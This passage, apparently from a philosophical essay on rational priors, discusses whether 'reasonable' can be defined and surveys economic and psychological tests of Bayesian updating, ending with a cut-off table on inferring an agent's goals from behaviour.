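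To find out whether "reasonable" is evaluative or descriptive, Baumgartner and Kneer studied which adjectives people join together, as in "reasonable and fair". They trained a program to classify adjectives by how positive or negative the adjectives paired with them are, and by how much this varies. The program classed "reasonable" as evaluative in most of its uses. It classed "careful", "ordinary" and "prudent" as descriptive, although courts often use these words interchangeably with "reasonable" when they instruct juries. Many people hear "prudent" as praise, so the method may not be entirely reliable, but its result for "reasonable" is plausible.

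If "reasonable" is an evaluative word, that helps explain why people resist definitions of it. If someone defines a reasonable prior as a regular one, a critic can accept that the dogmatic prior is regular and still ask whether it is reasonable, without contradicting himself. He can ask the same question about a prior that favours short programs or matches local frequencies. The philosopher G. E. Moore made this argument about "good" in 1903. Each definition in effect recommends one kind of prior, so anyone who doesn't want to recommend that kind has a reason to reject the definition.

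This can't be the whole explanation, because people agree fairly well about what makes someone brave. They also agree about "reasonable" in many everyday cases. Almost everyone who accepts Ruth's starting point will say that 2/3 is a reasonable credence in urn A after a red ball, because it responds correctly to what she saw. Responding correctly to evidence is the descriptive part of the word's meaning. An initial prior has no evidence to respond to, so calling it reasonable expresses little more than approval. People approve of different things in a prior, such as symmetry or a good fit with the world, and these conflict. The word's evaluative use and the conflict between these criteria together explain much more of the disagreement than ambiguity or vagueness does.

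### Asking the agent

One way to avoid taking a side is to let each person judge her own behaviour. Gilboa (2014), in *Rationality and the Bayesian Paradigm*, calls behaviour irrational for a person if she feels uneasy or embarrassed when shown an analysis of it. The analysis can't include facts she didn't have at the time or reasoning beyond her ability. Many people choose differently when the same options are worded differently. Gilboa has seen his students do this in many classes, and none of them tried to defend it, so for them it was probably irrational. Hardly anyone is embarrassed at failing to play perfect chess, since nobody knows how to, so that failure usually isn't irrational by this definition.

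Gilboa thinks this definition is useful because theorists can use it to decide what to do when people violate a theory. If people are embarrassed by the violation, it makes sense to teach them the theory. If they aren't, the theorists should accept the behaviour and change their description of it.

He also admits that many theorists would see severe weaknesses in the definition. We can't tell whether someone is rational from what she does alone, because we also need to know how she feels about it, and she may hide this. Whether she counts as rational also depends on her education and culture. And a person who can't follow the analysis won't be embarrassed by it, so he counts as rational when a brighter person who made the same choice does not.

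The deluded student shows how serious this problem is for priors. We can point out to him that no exam result could change his mind. That would embarrass a modest student, but he replies that a genius has no need to change his mind about being one, so he passes the test. The woman who fears a curse may pass it too, because we aren't allowed to tell her anything new about what happens to people who leave home with their umbrellas intact.

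Gilboa also has a stricter standard. A decision is subjectively rational if nobody can convince the person who made it that it is wrong, and objectively rational if others can convince her that it is right. In his example, someone's only aim is a long life, so it is objectively rational for her not to smoke. When he wrote, experts still disagreed about the dangers of mobile phones, so she could use one or avoid it and be subjectively rational either way.

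Most priors can meet only the weaker standard. If one person gives an event a probability of 0.6, another gives it 0.4 and neither can persuade the other, neither number is objectively rational. Gilboa asks whether the first person should feel comfortable with an estimate she can't justify. He also imagines seeing a poster for a talk called "Arbodytes and Cyclophines" and having to state the probability that all Arbodytes are Cyclophines. Any number would be arbitrary, and he suspects that many people would feel more comfortable with a theory that lets them say they don't know. His standard may therefore count against having a precise prior.

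Gilboa explains objective rationality in terms of what a "reasonable person" could be convinced of, which uses the word we wanted to define. He suggests picking someone at random from our society and showing her all the evidence and arguments. That makes the standard testable, but also dependent on what most people in that society would accept.

### Choosing what others would choose

In *Rationality as Conformity*, Hosni and Paris (2005) make other people's choices the standard of rationality from the start. Paris and Alena Vencovská had earlier shown that a few common-sense principles completely determine the probabilities someone should assign in certain problems. Their colleagues agreed that it would be foolish to break these principles, but nobody could find a more basic justification for them, like the one the Dutch book argument gives for the axioms of probability. Hosni and Paris suggest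 that the principles seem sensible because people who follow them end up with similar probabilities.

They study this idea in a simple game. Ruth and Paul each see the same list of strings of 0s and 1s, and they win if they choose the same string. They can't communicate, and each may see the rows and columns in a different order, so they can't just agree to choose the first string. Each needs a rule for narrowing down the list, and then picks at random from the strings that remain.

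One approach is to set principles for rules that pick favourites from a list of strings of 0s and 1s. Reordering the columns should make no difference. If the list gets shorter and some favourites remain, they should be the new favourites. Facts about unrelated columns should be irrelevant. Hosni and Paris prove that only three rules obey all these principles: keep every string, keep those with the most 1s, or keep those with the most 0s.

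Another approach is to look for the string that is hardest to confuse with any other. This can lead to a different choice:

| Strings on the list | Rule of most 1s | Rule of least confusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0011, 0110, 1100, 1111 | Keeps only 1111 | Keeps more than one |
| 0011, 0110, 1100 | Keeps all three | Keeps only 0110 |

On the shorter list, 0110 stands out because it is the only string that shares a 1 with each of the others. On the longer list, 1111 stands out as well, so the rule of least confusion doesn't pick out a single string. Each rule works perfectly on one list and fails on the other. To use whichever rule works better, Ruth and Paul would have to agree on what counts as better, and they can't talk.

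Even the principles are open to doubt. Hosni and Paris describe a list of six strings, 1100, 0110, 0011, 1001, 0000 and 1111, from which most people would pick 0000 or 1111. If we cross out 0110, 0011 and 1001, both favourites remain, but 1100 becomes the obvious choice. Hosni and Paris end up with four working rules and say they can have little confidence that there aren't other rules that give entirely different answers. They write that what "rational" means here may be "more easily felt than described".

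Conformity is a good aim for people who need to coordinate, and it may explain why some principles feel like common sense, but it is a bad test of whether a prior is sensible. In a town where everyone fears the curse, the woman conforms perfectly by breaking her umbrella. Hosni and Paris also assume that the players are like-minded. In real life, someone who wanted to conform would first have to form beliefs about who thinks as she does, and she would already need a prior to do that.

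### Stipulating a definition or doing without one

We could define "reasonable" ourselves. Mathematicians do this all the time, and it often helps. If the theorem about players who learn to predict each other had come with a definition of a "reasonable" prior, readers could have checked which priors qualified.

Stipulating a definition doesn't settle which prior anyone should have, though. If we define "reasonable" to mean "regular", the woman who fears a curse can have a reasonable prior. If we define it to exclude her prior, she can agree that her prior isn't reasonable in our sense and ask why she should care. We would then have to explain what is wrong with her prior, and only that explanation would give her a reason to change it.

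Some legal theorists define reasonable care by a formula named after the American judge Learned Hand. In Tobia and colleagues' version, someone is careless if she omits a precaution that costs less than the probability of an injury multiplied by the cost of that injury. Suppose a $100 railing would prevent an accident costing $50,000. The building's owner should install it if the probability of the accident is above 0.002. If she puts the probability at 0.001 and the injured man's lawyer puts it at 0.01, the court has to decide which to use, because the formula doesn't provide a way to choose.

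The legal philosopher John Gardner argues for leaving "reasonable" open. As Tobia and colleagues explain his view, lawmakers deliberately use the word to leave a question to ordinary judgement, so that a court can consider every relevant reason in context. On this view, strict rules would give people clearer guidance but lead to less just decisions. Other scholars worry that this gives judges too much discretion, and want a theory to limit it.

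Gardner's case has some force for priors too. Any list of criteria would probably admit some absurd prior that nobody had thought of, and an open standard lets us reject it when it turns up. Lewis left "reasonable" undefined, and people can still use his principle to decide how to treat known chances, however they define the word. But a jury's verdict settles a court case even if no juror can define "reasonable", and nobody has that authority over initial priors. If someone defends the woman's broken umbrellas by saying that her prior is reasonable, the whole defence depends on a word that each reader will interpret differently.

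## Tests of rationality that leave the prior open

We can criticise some choices without defining a reasonable prior. In Ruth's game, betting only on white does worse than betting only on red whichever urn she has, so we can object to it without saying how probable she should think urn A is. Economists and psychologists have built rationality tests on this idea. The tester takes data about what a person believes or does, and specifies a class of permitted priors and utilities. The person passes if a rational agent with some permitted prior and utilities could have produced the same data.

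A test has power only if some possible data would fail it. Suppose we allow any prior probability for urn A but assume that Ruth trusts the description of the urns and prefers more money to less. If we find out what she would do after each colour, one of her four possible policies fails: accepting the bet only after a white ball. Someone who tossed a coin to make each decision would therefore fail a quarter of the time. If we see only what she does after a red ball, the test has no power, because she passes whether she accepts or declines the bet. It also has no power if we allow her to suspect that someone has swapped the labels on the urns, because then accepting only after a white ball passes too.

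### Checks of coherence

A test can permit every coherent prior and still rule out some answers if it asks for several related probabilities. Someone whose credences in a claim and its negation add up to 1.05 fails, and a Dutch book exploits this fault. A subtler mistake is to confuse the probability of A given B with that of B given A. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in 1974, and Gilboa and colleagues also mention it. Suppose a doctor says that 1 per cent of her patients have a certain disease, that 10 per cent test positive, and that 90 per cent of those with the disease test positive. The probability that a patient with a positive result has the disease must then be 0.01 × 0.9 / 0.1, or 9 per cent. If she says 90 per cent, she is incoherent, and we can tell without knowing anything about the disease.

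Choices can also fail to fit any prior. In Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". If the prize is the same each time, the first preference requires red to be more probable than black. The second requires black to be more probable than red, since yellow wins both of those bets.

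Gilboa and colleagues don't require a rational person to have a precise prior, so on their view someone can fail this test without being irrational. Ruth's choices even fit a prior if she believes that the host fills the urn after hearing her bet and always does so to minimize her chance of winning. A bet on black then has no chance of winning, while a bet on red has one chance in three. "Black or yellow" has two chances in three and "red or yellow" has only one, so both her choices are right given that belief.

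These checks also require more than one answer, because any single probability from 0 to 1 passes. A consistent set of absurd probabilities passes too, so the deluded student can pass every check.

### What the subjects think is going on

Suspicion of this kind is a general problem for experiments on how people update. Suppose urn A has more red balls than urn B, and a subject who starts at 0.4 for urn A drops to 0.2 after seeing a red ball. She is correct if she believes that the experimenter chooses which ball to show, and shows a red one only three eighths as often when the urn is A as when it is B. Bayes' theorem then takes her odds for A from 2 to 3 down to 1 to 4, which is a probability of 0.2. A subject who stays at 0.4 may think the experimenter would have shown a red ball from either urn.

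Shmaya and Yariv (2016), in *Experiments on Decisions under Uncertainty*, show that if we place no restrictions on how subjects understand an experiment, any behaviour is consistent with standard updating. This includes behaviour that looks like overconfidence or clinging to an old belief. An experimenter who reports that people update badly is therefore also assuming something about how the subjects understood the experiment.

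Some designs make that assumption safer. Shmaya and Yariv find that standard updating has testable implications when the procedure restricts what subjects can suppose, and they suggest that generating the information during the experiment plausibly does this. If a subject watches someone draw the ball, she knows that it may be red or white. If she updates in the standard way, her prior is an average of the posteriors she would have after each colour, weighted by how probable she thinks each colour is. It must therefore lie between the two posteriors if they differ. A subject who starts at 0.4 and would move to 0.5 after red and 0.45 after white fails the test, because her prior is below both posteriors.

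But a subject passes even if she would move to 0.3 after red and 0.6 after white, and so seems to be reading the colours backwards. The experimenter can fail her only if he assumes that she believes what he told her about the urns.

Outside the laboratory, people often have no description of how their evidence was produced. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) (DGP stands for "data-generating process") studies how people change their minds after a recommendation from an AI system when they don't know how it produces its recommendations. If they are allowed any view of how the system works, any prior strictly between 0 and 1 can lead to any posterior strictly between 0 and 1. Only a prior of zero has a testable consequence, since it must stay at zero. Someone who was certain that the system's answer was wrong and then moved a long way towards it can't have been updating by Bayes' theorem.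 Most people would call her more sensible than the deluded student, even though she is less Bayesian.

### How little updating rules out

Molavi (2021), in *The Empirical Content of Bayesianism*, considers a test that uses many people at once, under conditions that favor the tester. A very large number of people start with the same prior, receive independent signals and interpret them in the same way. The tester sees their prior and all their posteriors without error. The only thing the tester can't see is what signals they expected.

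In Molavi's example there are two possible states, which we can call high and low, and everyone starts by giving each a probability of 1/2. Later, a quarter of them give "high" a probability of 0.8 and the rest are certain of it. Everyone has moved in the same direction, and the average belief has gone from 0.5 to 0.95. It's tempting to say that they should have seen this coming and been more confident to begin with. But they updated correctly if they started with these joint probabilities:

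| | Signal that leads to 0.8 | Signal that leads to certainty | Some other signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Low | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.4375 |

Each row adds up to 0.5, which matches their prior. The probability of "high" is 0.25 / 0.3125, or 0.8, given the signal in the first column, and 1 given the signal in the second. They also thought there was a 43.75 per cent chance of another signal, which would have shown that the state was low, but nobody received it. They updated correctly despite being badly wrong about the signals.

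The verdict depends on how much we require them to know about the signals. Molavi compares his own standard with two stricter ones, the second of which comes from Shmaya and Yariv:

| What people must know about the signals | What the data must then satisfy | Verdict on the example |
|---|---|---|
| How often each one occurs | The average posterior equals the prior | Fail |
| Which ones can occur | The prior is an average of the posteriors, with some positive weight on each | Fail |
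| Only that the ones that do occur are possible | No possibility with a prior of zero gains any probability | Pass |

When there are finitely many possibilities, Bayesian updating implies only the condition in the last row. If the prior gives each possibility some probability, every collection of posteriors meets that condition. Molavi concludes that almost any way of changing one's mind looks to an outside observer like Bayesian updating on a mistaken view of the evidence.

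Bayesian updating is a little more testable when the possibilities have no upper limit, as with next year's price of a house. A signal with a prior probability of 1/10 can multiply the probability of a hypothesis by at most 10, since the hypothesis and the signal together can't be more probable than the hypothesis was alone. Suppose someone's new beliefs give extreme prices a hundred times their old probability, still more extreme prices a million times, and so on without limit. No signal with a positive probability could have produced that change. Molavi (2025) finds in *Misspecified Bayesianism* that Bayesian updating therefore rules out posteriors with heavier tails than the prior, though he still doubts that anyone can test it in many settings.

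We can learn even less from choices than from stated beliefs. *Dynamic Choices and Common Learning* (2021) considers agents who share the same beliefs and make a series of choices as they learn. Some patterns of choice fit no shared beliefs, so we can sometimes reject the model as a whole. But whenever some sequence of beliefs fits the choices, Bayesian updating could have produced those beliefs, whatever method the agents actually used to respond to new information.

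A test can detect more violations if people are asked in advance what they expect to believe. According to *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026), Aislinn Bohren and Daniel Hauser worked out in 2023 when such forecasts and later beliefs are jointly consistent with Bayesian updating on a possibly mistaken model. In Molavi's example, someone who said beforehand that she would end up at either 0.8 or 1 would fail, because no average of those numbers is 0.5, but someone who mentioned the other signal could pass.

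### Better than the median driver

The economists Jean-Pierre Benoît and Juan Dubra argued in *Apparent Overconfidence* (2011) that people aren't necessarily overconfident when most of them think they drive better than the median driver. Everyone could have the same accurate prior and update it correctly, and most people could still put themselves in the better half. Surveys often find that most people do, and many psychologists have taken this as proof of overconfidence, since only half of drivers can be in the better half.

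Suppose there are 1,000 new drivers. The better 500 never cause an accident, and 200 of the worse 500 cause one in their first year. No driver knows at first which half she is in, so each starts with a probability of 1/2 of being in the better half. After a year, the 200 who have caused an accident know that they are in the worse half. Of the 800 who haven't, 500 are in the better half, so each of the 800 should be 62.5 per cent confident of being in it. If a survey asks drivers which half they are probably in, 80 per cent will say the better one, and all of them will have answered rationally.

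If only 50 of the worse drivers caused accidents, 95 per cent of all drivers could rationally conclude that they are probably above the median. On a difficult task, where only the best few succeed, most people should instead conclude that they are probably below it.

The survey can't reveal overconfidence because it records only which side of 1/2 each person is on. Asking for each person's probability would let the test detect some overconfidence. In the example the probabilities average 0.8 × 62.5, or 50 per cent, as they must if the drivers' shared prior is accurate. If the 800 had each said 80 per cent, the average would have been at least 64 per cent and the group would have failed the test. Asking about the top fifth instead of the top half also helps. At most 40 per cent of drivers can rationally think they have an even chance or better of being in the top fifth, since otherwise the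 average probability would be above 20 per cent.

Both improved tests assume an accurate common prior. If each driver could start with any opinion of herself, all 1,000 could be nearly certain of being in the better half without breaking the rules of updating.

### Movement and uncertainty

Another test is possible when a person's beliefs are recorded at many points in time. A person who often changes her mind should, on average, be learning something. She may not be updating rationally if her beliefs swing widely without bringing her closer to an answer, or if she becomes very sure with hardly any change along the way. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, express this idea as an equation.

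Suppose someone's probability for a claim is p₀ at first, then p₁, p₂ and so on. Her movement is the sum of the squared changes:

(p₁ − p₀)² + (p₂ − p₁)² + …

Her uncertainty at any time is p(1 − p), which is greatest when p is 1/2 and zero when she is certain. Uncertainty reduction is her uncertainty at the start minus her uncertainty at the end. Augenblick and Rabin prove that for a Bayesian whose beliefs are accurate, expected movement equals expected uncertainty reduction, whatever kind of evidence she receives.

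To prove this, note that if her probability goes from p to q in one step, her movement minus her uncertainty reduction is (2p − 1)(p − q). An accurate Bayesian's next probability equals her present one on average, because otherwise she should already have changed it. So p − q averages zero, and so does the whole expression. The same is true of the sum over any number of steps.

Suppose Ruth gives a claim a probability of 1/2 and receives two independent signals, each of which is right 80 per cent of the time. After the first signal, she gives the side it supports a probability of 0.8. The second signal matches the first with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 0.68, and if it does, her probability for that side rises to about 0.94. If the signals differ, they cancel out and she returns to 1/2.

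| Second signal | Probability | Movement | Uncertainty reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the first | 0.68 | 0.110 | 0.195 |
| Disagrees | 0.32 | 0.180 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.132 | 0.132 |

Paul sees the same signals but thinks they are right 90 per cent of the time. The first signal moves him to 0.9. If the second matches it, he goes to about 0.99, and if it differs, he too returns to 1/2.

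| Second signal | Probability | Movement | Uncertainty reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the first | 0.68 | 0.168 | 0.238 |
| Disagrees | 0.32 | 0.320 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.216 | 0.162 |

His beliefs move about a third more than they should for the amount of uncertainty they remove, so with enough data he will fail the test. Yet he applies Bayes' theorem perfectly, and his only mistake is to overestimate how good the signals are. If they were as good as he thinks, they would agree 82 per cent of the time, and his average belief movement and average uncertainty reduction would both be 0.195.

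The test therefore rejects the joint claim that someone updates correctly and has accurate beliefs about the evidence. Her numbers alone don't show which part is false. An economist might say that Paul overreacts, because a signal that should multiply his odds by 4 multiplies them by 9. Molavi would point out that Paul could equally be a Bayesian with a wrong model.

### What the test catches and what it misses

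Augenblick and Rabin connect their test to four familiar biases. Suppose someone gives a claim a probability of 1/5 and is about to receive one signal that is right 80 per cent of the time. A Bayesian would go to 1/17 if the signal is against the claim and 1/2 if it is in favour. The biased agents in this table square either the odds from the prior or those from the signal, or take their square root:

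| Bias | After a signal against | After a signal in favour | Movement compared with uncertainty reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreaction to the signal | 1/65 | 4/5 | Too much |
| Underreaction to the signal | 1/9 | 1/3 | Too little |
| Neglect of the prior | 1/9 | 2/3 | Too much |
| Exaggeration of the prior | 1/65 | 1/5 | Too little |

In simulations with 100 sequences of beliefs, the test detected moderate overreaction 62 per cent of the time. Tests for a correlation between one change of belief and earlier ones detected the overreaction at most 14 per cent of the time.

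Mistaken priors are harder to catch unless they are extreme. Suppose claims of a certain kind are true half the time, and an agent gives one of them a probability of 0.6 before learning whether it is true. Her average movement is 0.26 and her uncertainty reduction is 0.24, a small difference that would take a lot of data to detect. If she starts at 0.9, the figures are 0.41 and 0.09. In the simulations, Augenblick and Rabin's test rejected agents who started at 0.6 instead of 0.5 hardly more often than it rejected perfect ones. They suggest that this insensitivity may be an advantage for researchers who care more about flawed reasoning than about bad priors. It also means the test does little to identify a reasonable prior.

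Some people pass because their beliefs never change. The deluded student is always certain of his genius, so his movement and uncertainty reduction are both zero. The woman who fears a curse also passes, as long as her probability for it stays the same. Augenblick and Rabin point out that a researcher who knows the truth can add it to the end of the record. The student's probability would then go from 1 to 0, which is impossible for a Bayesian. The same can't be done for the woman until someone finds out whether the curse is real.

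A single person's record can be enough to reject the hypothesis that she is rational. If a rational person starts at 1/2 and eventually learns the truth, her expected movement, the sum of the squared changes in her credence, is 1/4. Movement is never negative, so it can exceed 5 at most 5 per cent of the time. A more careful proof lowers that threshold from 5 to about 2.07, which four swings between 0.1 and 0.9 would exceed. But a single record can't show that someone moved too little to be rational. Suppose a politician will win an election unless he makes a gaffe in the next 1,000 days, and an observer thinks he has an even chance of avoiding one. If he avoids one, her credence that he will win rises from 1/2 to 1 in tiny steps, and her total movement is less than 0.001 even though she is perfectly rational.

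### Forecasters, baseball and wages

The 2019 working version of Augenblick and Rabin's paper applies the test to three collections of beliefs:

| Source | Size | Movement as a share of uncertainty reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers forecasting world events, 2011–2014 | 3,408 people, 291 events | 120% |
| The baseball website FanGraphs, 2006–2010 | 11,753 games | 93% |
| The betting exchange Betfair | 286,257 sporting events | 105% |

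The forecasters changed their minds too much for what they learned. Random reporting errors would also add movement, but they would explain the whole excess only if a forecaster who believed 50 per cent typically misreported it by about 13 percentage points. The excess also seems to be a lasting trait. Among people who made more forecasts than average, excess movement in the first half of a year had a correlation of 0.71 with excess movement in the second half.

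FanGraphs estimates each team's chance of winning after every play, using the results of similar situations in past games. Its probabilities moved slightly too little. The test applies to any series of probabilities, including those calculated by a formula.

The Betfair figure is close to what the theory predicts, but an average can hide errors that cancel out. Augenblick and Rabin found overreaction early in the events and underreaction later. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports a related pattern, with people overreacting to weak evidence and underreacting to strong evidence in a controlled experiment and in betting and financial markets.

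The test needs some adjustment for quantities other than probabilities. If someone's expected profit keeps jumping between 1 cent and 99 cents, that alone doesn't show she is irrational. She may think there is a small chance of winning or losing billions, and slight changes in that chance could account for every jump. We also have to know how uncertain she is about the profit. Augenblick and Rabin show that the equation holds again if we replace p(1 − p) with the variance, the expected squared distance between the profit and her estimate.

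Brown and Chan (2025), in *How Much Can I Make?*, applied the test to a nationally representative survey of what people expected to earn. Beliefs moved 518 per cent as much as uncertainty fell, far more than among the forecasters, and simulations suggested that measurement error was unlikely to explain all of the excess. People also changed their beliefs more after offers that were better than they had expected. Brown and Chan conclude that people don't learn about wages as Bayesians do. But someone who updated perfectly and overestimated how much each offer revealed about her prospects would also show too much movement. To rule out this explanation, we would need to know what people thought an offer meant.

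## Tests of rationality that fix the prior or infer it

It is hard to tell whether people learn rationally from job offers, because nobody tells them how much an offer reveals. In a laboratory, an experimenter can state every probability that matters and compare each answer with the one Bayes' theorem gives. This makes the test much more powerful, as long as the subjects believe the stated probabilities. Where nobody can state the probabilities, a researcher may try to infer a person's prior from her behaviour, but the same behaviour usually fits many priors.

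### A prior from the roll of a die

In the 1990s the economists Mahmoud El-Gamal and David Grether tested students with bingo cages. Suppose cage A holds four red balls and two blue ones, and cage B holds three of each. The experimenter rolls a die out of sight, uses cage A if it shows 1 or 2 and cage B otherwise, then draws six balls, replacing each one before the next draw. The subject sees the balls and wins money if she names the right cage. In *Who is More Bayesian*, Mu, Rawat and colleagues (2025) write that the die gives her a "credible objective prior", which here is 1/3 for cage A.

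Suppose four of the six balls are red. She should say B, because this result is only 1.4 times as likely from A as from B, and B started out twice as probable. The probability of A is therefore 0.41. If she says A because the sample has exactly the same mixture as cage A, psychologists call her mistake the representativeness heuristic. The opposite mistake, sticking too closely to the prior, is called conservatism.

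Mu and colleagues reanalysed the answers of 382 people from several experiments of this kind. They measured efficiency, which is a person's chance of naming the right cage divided by the best possible chance. Average efficiency was above 96 per cent, though some people did much worse than others. They also gave the tasks to several versions of ChatGPT, which wrote out their reasoning. GPT-3.5, an early version, often left out the prior, while the later model o1 gave nearly perfect Bayesian answers.

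Without written reasoning, it is harder to say what went wrong. If a subject names cage A after four red balls, her answer is right if her prior for A was above 0.42. She may have ignored the die, or suspected that the experimenter did, and treated the cages as equally likely. Then her probability for A would be 0.58 and she would have updated perfectly. The experimenter can call her updating faulty only by assuming that she started at 1/3.

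Fang, Carp and Shapira (2011), in *Prior Divergence*, checked an assumption of this sort by asking 79 business students about it. They gave the students a well-known puzzle about buying a company. Each share is worth between $0 and $100 to the owner, who knows the exact value, and 50 per cent more to the buyer. The owner accepts any offer that covers the value. If all values are equally likely, an offer of $60 is accepted only when the value is at most $60, so the shares it buys are worth an average of $30 to the owner and $45 to the buyer. Every positive offer loses money on average in the same way, so the rational offer is $0. The students offered about $57 on average.

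Fang and her colleagues told 34 of the students, in an underlined sentence, that all values were equally likely. When these students wrote down their own probabilities, only 16 (47%) made them equal. Of the 45 students who hadn't seen the sentence, 16 (36%) wrote down equal probabilities, and the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance.

An unusual prior can make a high offer sensible. Someone who is sure that the shares are worth $60 to the owner should offer $60 and gain $30. Fang and colleagues therefore compared each offer with what the shares would be worth to that student on average if the owner accepted, according to her own probabilities. By this measure, students who expected high values didn't overbid, while those who gave equal probabilities, as the experimenters did, overbid the most, by about $13.

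This measure is too lenient, though. In an example from Fang and her colleagues, a student puts 60 per cent of her probability on values below $20, spreads the rest evenly between $20 and $60, and offers $40. If the owner accepts, the shares are worth $22.50 to her on average, so they count only $17.50 of her offer as overbidding. But with those probabilities every positive offer loses money on average, so all $40 is a mistake. They also report a correlation of 0.81 between the offers and their benchmark, but they calculate the benchmark partly from the offer. For a student who spreads her probability evenly, the benchmark is always about three quarters of her offer. The study is good evidence that people don't adopt a prior just because an experimenter states it, and much weaker evidence that their own priors justify what they do.

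### Scoring an agent across all environments

A die can fix the prior for one task. To measure how well an agent does in general, a tester has to decide how much each possible task counts. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007 to use a universal prior for this. The Legg-Hutter intelligence of a policy π is

Υ(π) = the sum, over all environments ν, of w(ν) × V(π, ν)

Here V(π, ν) is the policy's expected total reward in environment ν, and w(ν) is the universal prior's weight on ν. In Leike and Hutter's version, every score lies between 0 and 1. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the tester uses AIXI's own prior, because AIXI maximises this sum.

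The weights can decide which of two agents looks more intelligent, as a test with just two environments shows:

| | Value in environment 1 | Value in environment 2 | Score with weights 0.9 and 0.1 | Score with weights 0.1 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always pull left | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Always pull right | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.18 |

Leike and Hutter proved that a universal prior leaves the tester just as much freedom. Suppose AIXI would begin by pulling the left lever. They construct an environment in which the reward is 0 forever after that first pull and 1 forever after any other first action. The tester gives this environment a weight of 0.999 and divides the remaining 0.001 among all environments in proportion to their old weights. The new prior is still universal, but AIXI now scores at most 0.001, and any agent that begins differently scores at least 0.999, whatever it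 does afterwards.

They also proved that every computable policy, even doing nothing, can score as close as we like to the highest possible under a suitable universal prior. The proof uses a dogmatic prior, under which the best policy is to imitate the chosen one. AIXI's score can also come as close as we like to the lowest possible if AIXI uses a suitable dogmatic prior while the tester keeps her own.

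The invariance theorem limits how much the length of a description can differ between two machines, but it doesn't prevent any of these reversals. A high score shows that an agent does well in the environments that the tester's prior weights heavily. That may be worth knowing, but readers can't interpret the score unless the tester also states the prior.

### The same bets from different priors

We might try to infer a person's prior from her preferences instead of choosing one for her. Savage's theorem derives a unique probability function from those preferences, but Karni (2007), in *Bayesian Decision Theory and the Representation of Beliefs*, points out that the function is unique only if a given outcome has the same utility for her in every state of the world. Savage's axioms don't imply this, and no choice between the acts in his framework can test it.

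Suppose one woman gives rain a probability of 1/2, and each dollar is worth twice as much to her on a rainy day, perhaps because she then has to pay for taxis. Another woman gives rain a probability of 2/3, and a dollar is worth the same to her in any weather. They consider three bets:

| If it rains | If it is dry | Value to the first woman | Value to the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win $10 | Lose $15 | ½ × 20 − ½ × 15 = 2.50 | ⅔ × 10 − ⅓ × 15 = 1.67 |
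| Win $10 | Lose $20 | ½ × 20 − ½ × 20 = 0 | ⅔ × 10 − ⅓ × 20 = 0 |
| Win $10 | Lose $25 | ½ × 20 − ½ × 25 = −2.50 | ⅔ × 10 − ⅓ × 25 = −1.67 |

Any bet is worth 1.5 times as much to the first woman as to the second, so they accept and decline exactly the same bets. Karni shows more generally that we can multiply each state's probability by any positive number, divide the utilities in that state by the same number, and rescale the probabilities to add up to 1 without changing the person's choices. This can turn her prior into any other that treats the same states as possible, so all we can learn from her bets alone is which states she rules out.

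Watching her learn doesn't help. Suppose a barometer is three times as likely to fall before rain as before a dry day. Seeing it fall raises the first woman's probability of rain from 1/2 to 3/4 and the second's from 2/3 to 6/7. For both of them, a dollar if it rains then counts six times as much as a dollar if it stays dry, so they still make the same bets.

Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, discusses a case where the probability inferred from a person's choice depends on how much she values money in each outcome. A man is paralysed and may or may not recover within a year. His wife can pay $10,000 for insurance that pays $100,000 if he doesn't, and she is indifferent about buying it. If money is worth the same to her either way, she must think he has a 90 per cent chance of recovering. But she may value money more if he recovers, because they could enjoy it together. If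 money would be worth three times as much to her in that case, her indifference implies a probability of only 75 per cent. Savage and Aumann discussed an earlier version of this example by letter. Savage agreed that the problem was serious but was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

Tsakas proposes to ask her about something else. Suppose the husband joins a trial in which he has an equal chance of getting a new drug or a placebo. She cares whether he recovers, but once that is settled, it makes no difference to her which of the two he took. So we can offer her bets on whether he took the drug that count only if he recovers, and others that count only if he doesn't. Suppose they reveal probabilities of 0.6 and 1/3. If r is her probability that he recovers, then

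0.6r + ⅓(1 − r) = 0.5

because the overall chance of the drug is 0.5. This makes r equal to 0.625. Her probability that he would recover on the placebo is 0.4 × 0.625 / 0.5, or 0.5, and that is what she believed before anyone mentioned a drug. The method still depends on an assumption, and it would fail if the drug had side effects that she worried about. But it is easier to believe that she doesn't care which pill he took than that she doesn't care whether he recovers.

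Karni's own solution uses actions that affect what happens. A man may start exercising to reduce his risk of a heart attack, and buy life insurance at the same time. If we describe him with the wrong prior, we can still adjust his utilities to fit his present choices, including whether to exercise. But new information changes the adjustment we need, and can change it by different amounts for different actions, so after some piece of news the wrong description will predict the wrong choice. Karni proves that under certain conditions only one prior avoids such errors. His proof assumes that the man updates by Bayes' rule, so a researcher who infers the man's prior this way has already assumed much of what a test of rationality would examine.

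The wrong prior can cause practical problems. In one of Karni's examples, a boat owner writes a contract to make his skipper train hard for a race. He assumes that the skipper shares his probabilities and doesn't realise that the skipper cares about winning for its own sake. These two errors cancel out, and the contract works. Then one of the rival boats withdraws, and the owner writes a new contract using the same assumptions. Karni argues that the skipper may sign this one and hardly train.

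### Goals and mistakes

Karni's people all maximise expected utility. Without that assumption, we can infer even less from behaviour. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider a machine that watches a person to learn what she wants. They describe her by a reward function, which represents her goals, and a planner, which covers everything about how she turns those goals into behaviour, including her biases and false beliefs. The machine observes only the behaviour that the two produce together.

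Suppose it has watched the woman who breaks an umbrella every morning and can predict everything she will do. All of these descriptions fit:

| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| To stay dry and safe | She picks what seems best, but believes in a curse |
| To get wet and meet with disaster | She picks what seems worst, and believes in a curse |
| To break umbrellas | She picks the best option |
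| To keep umbrellas whole | She picks the worst option |
| Nothing | She would act like this whatever she wanted |

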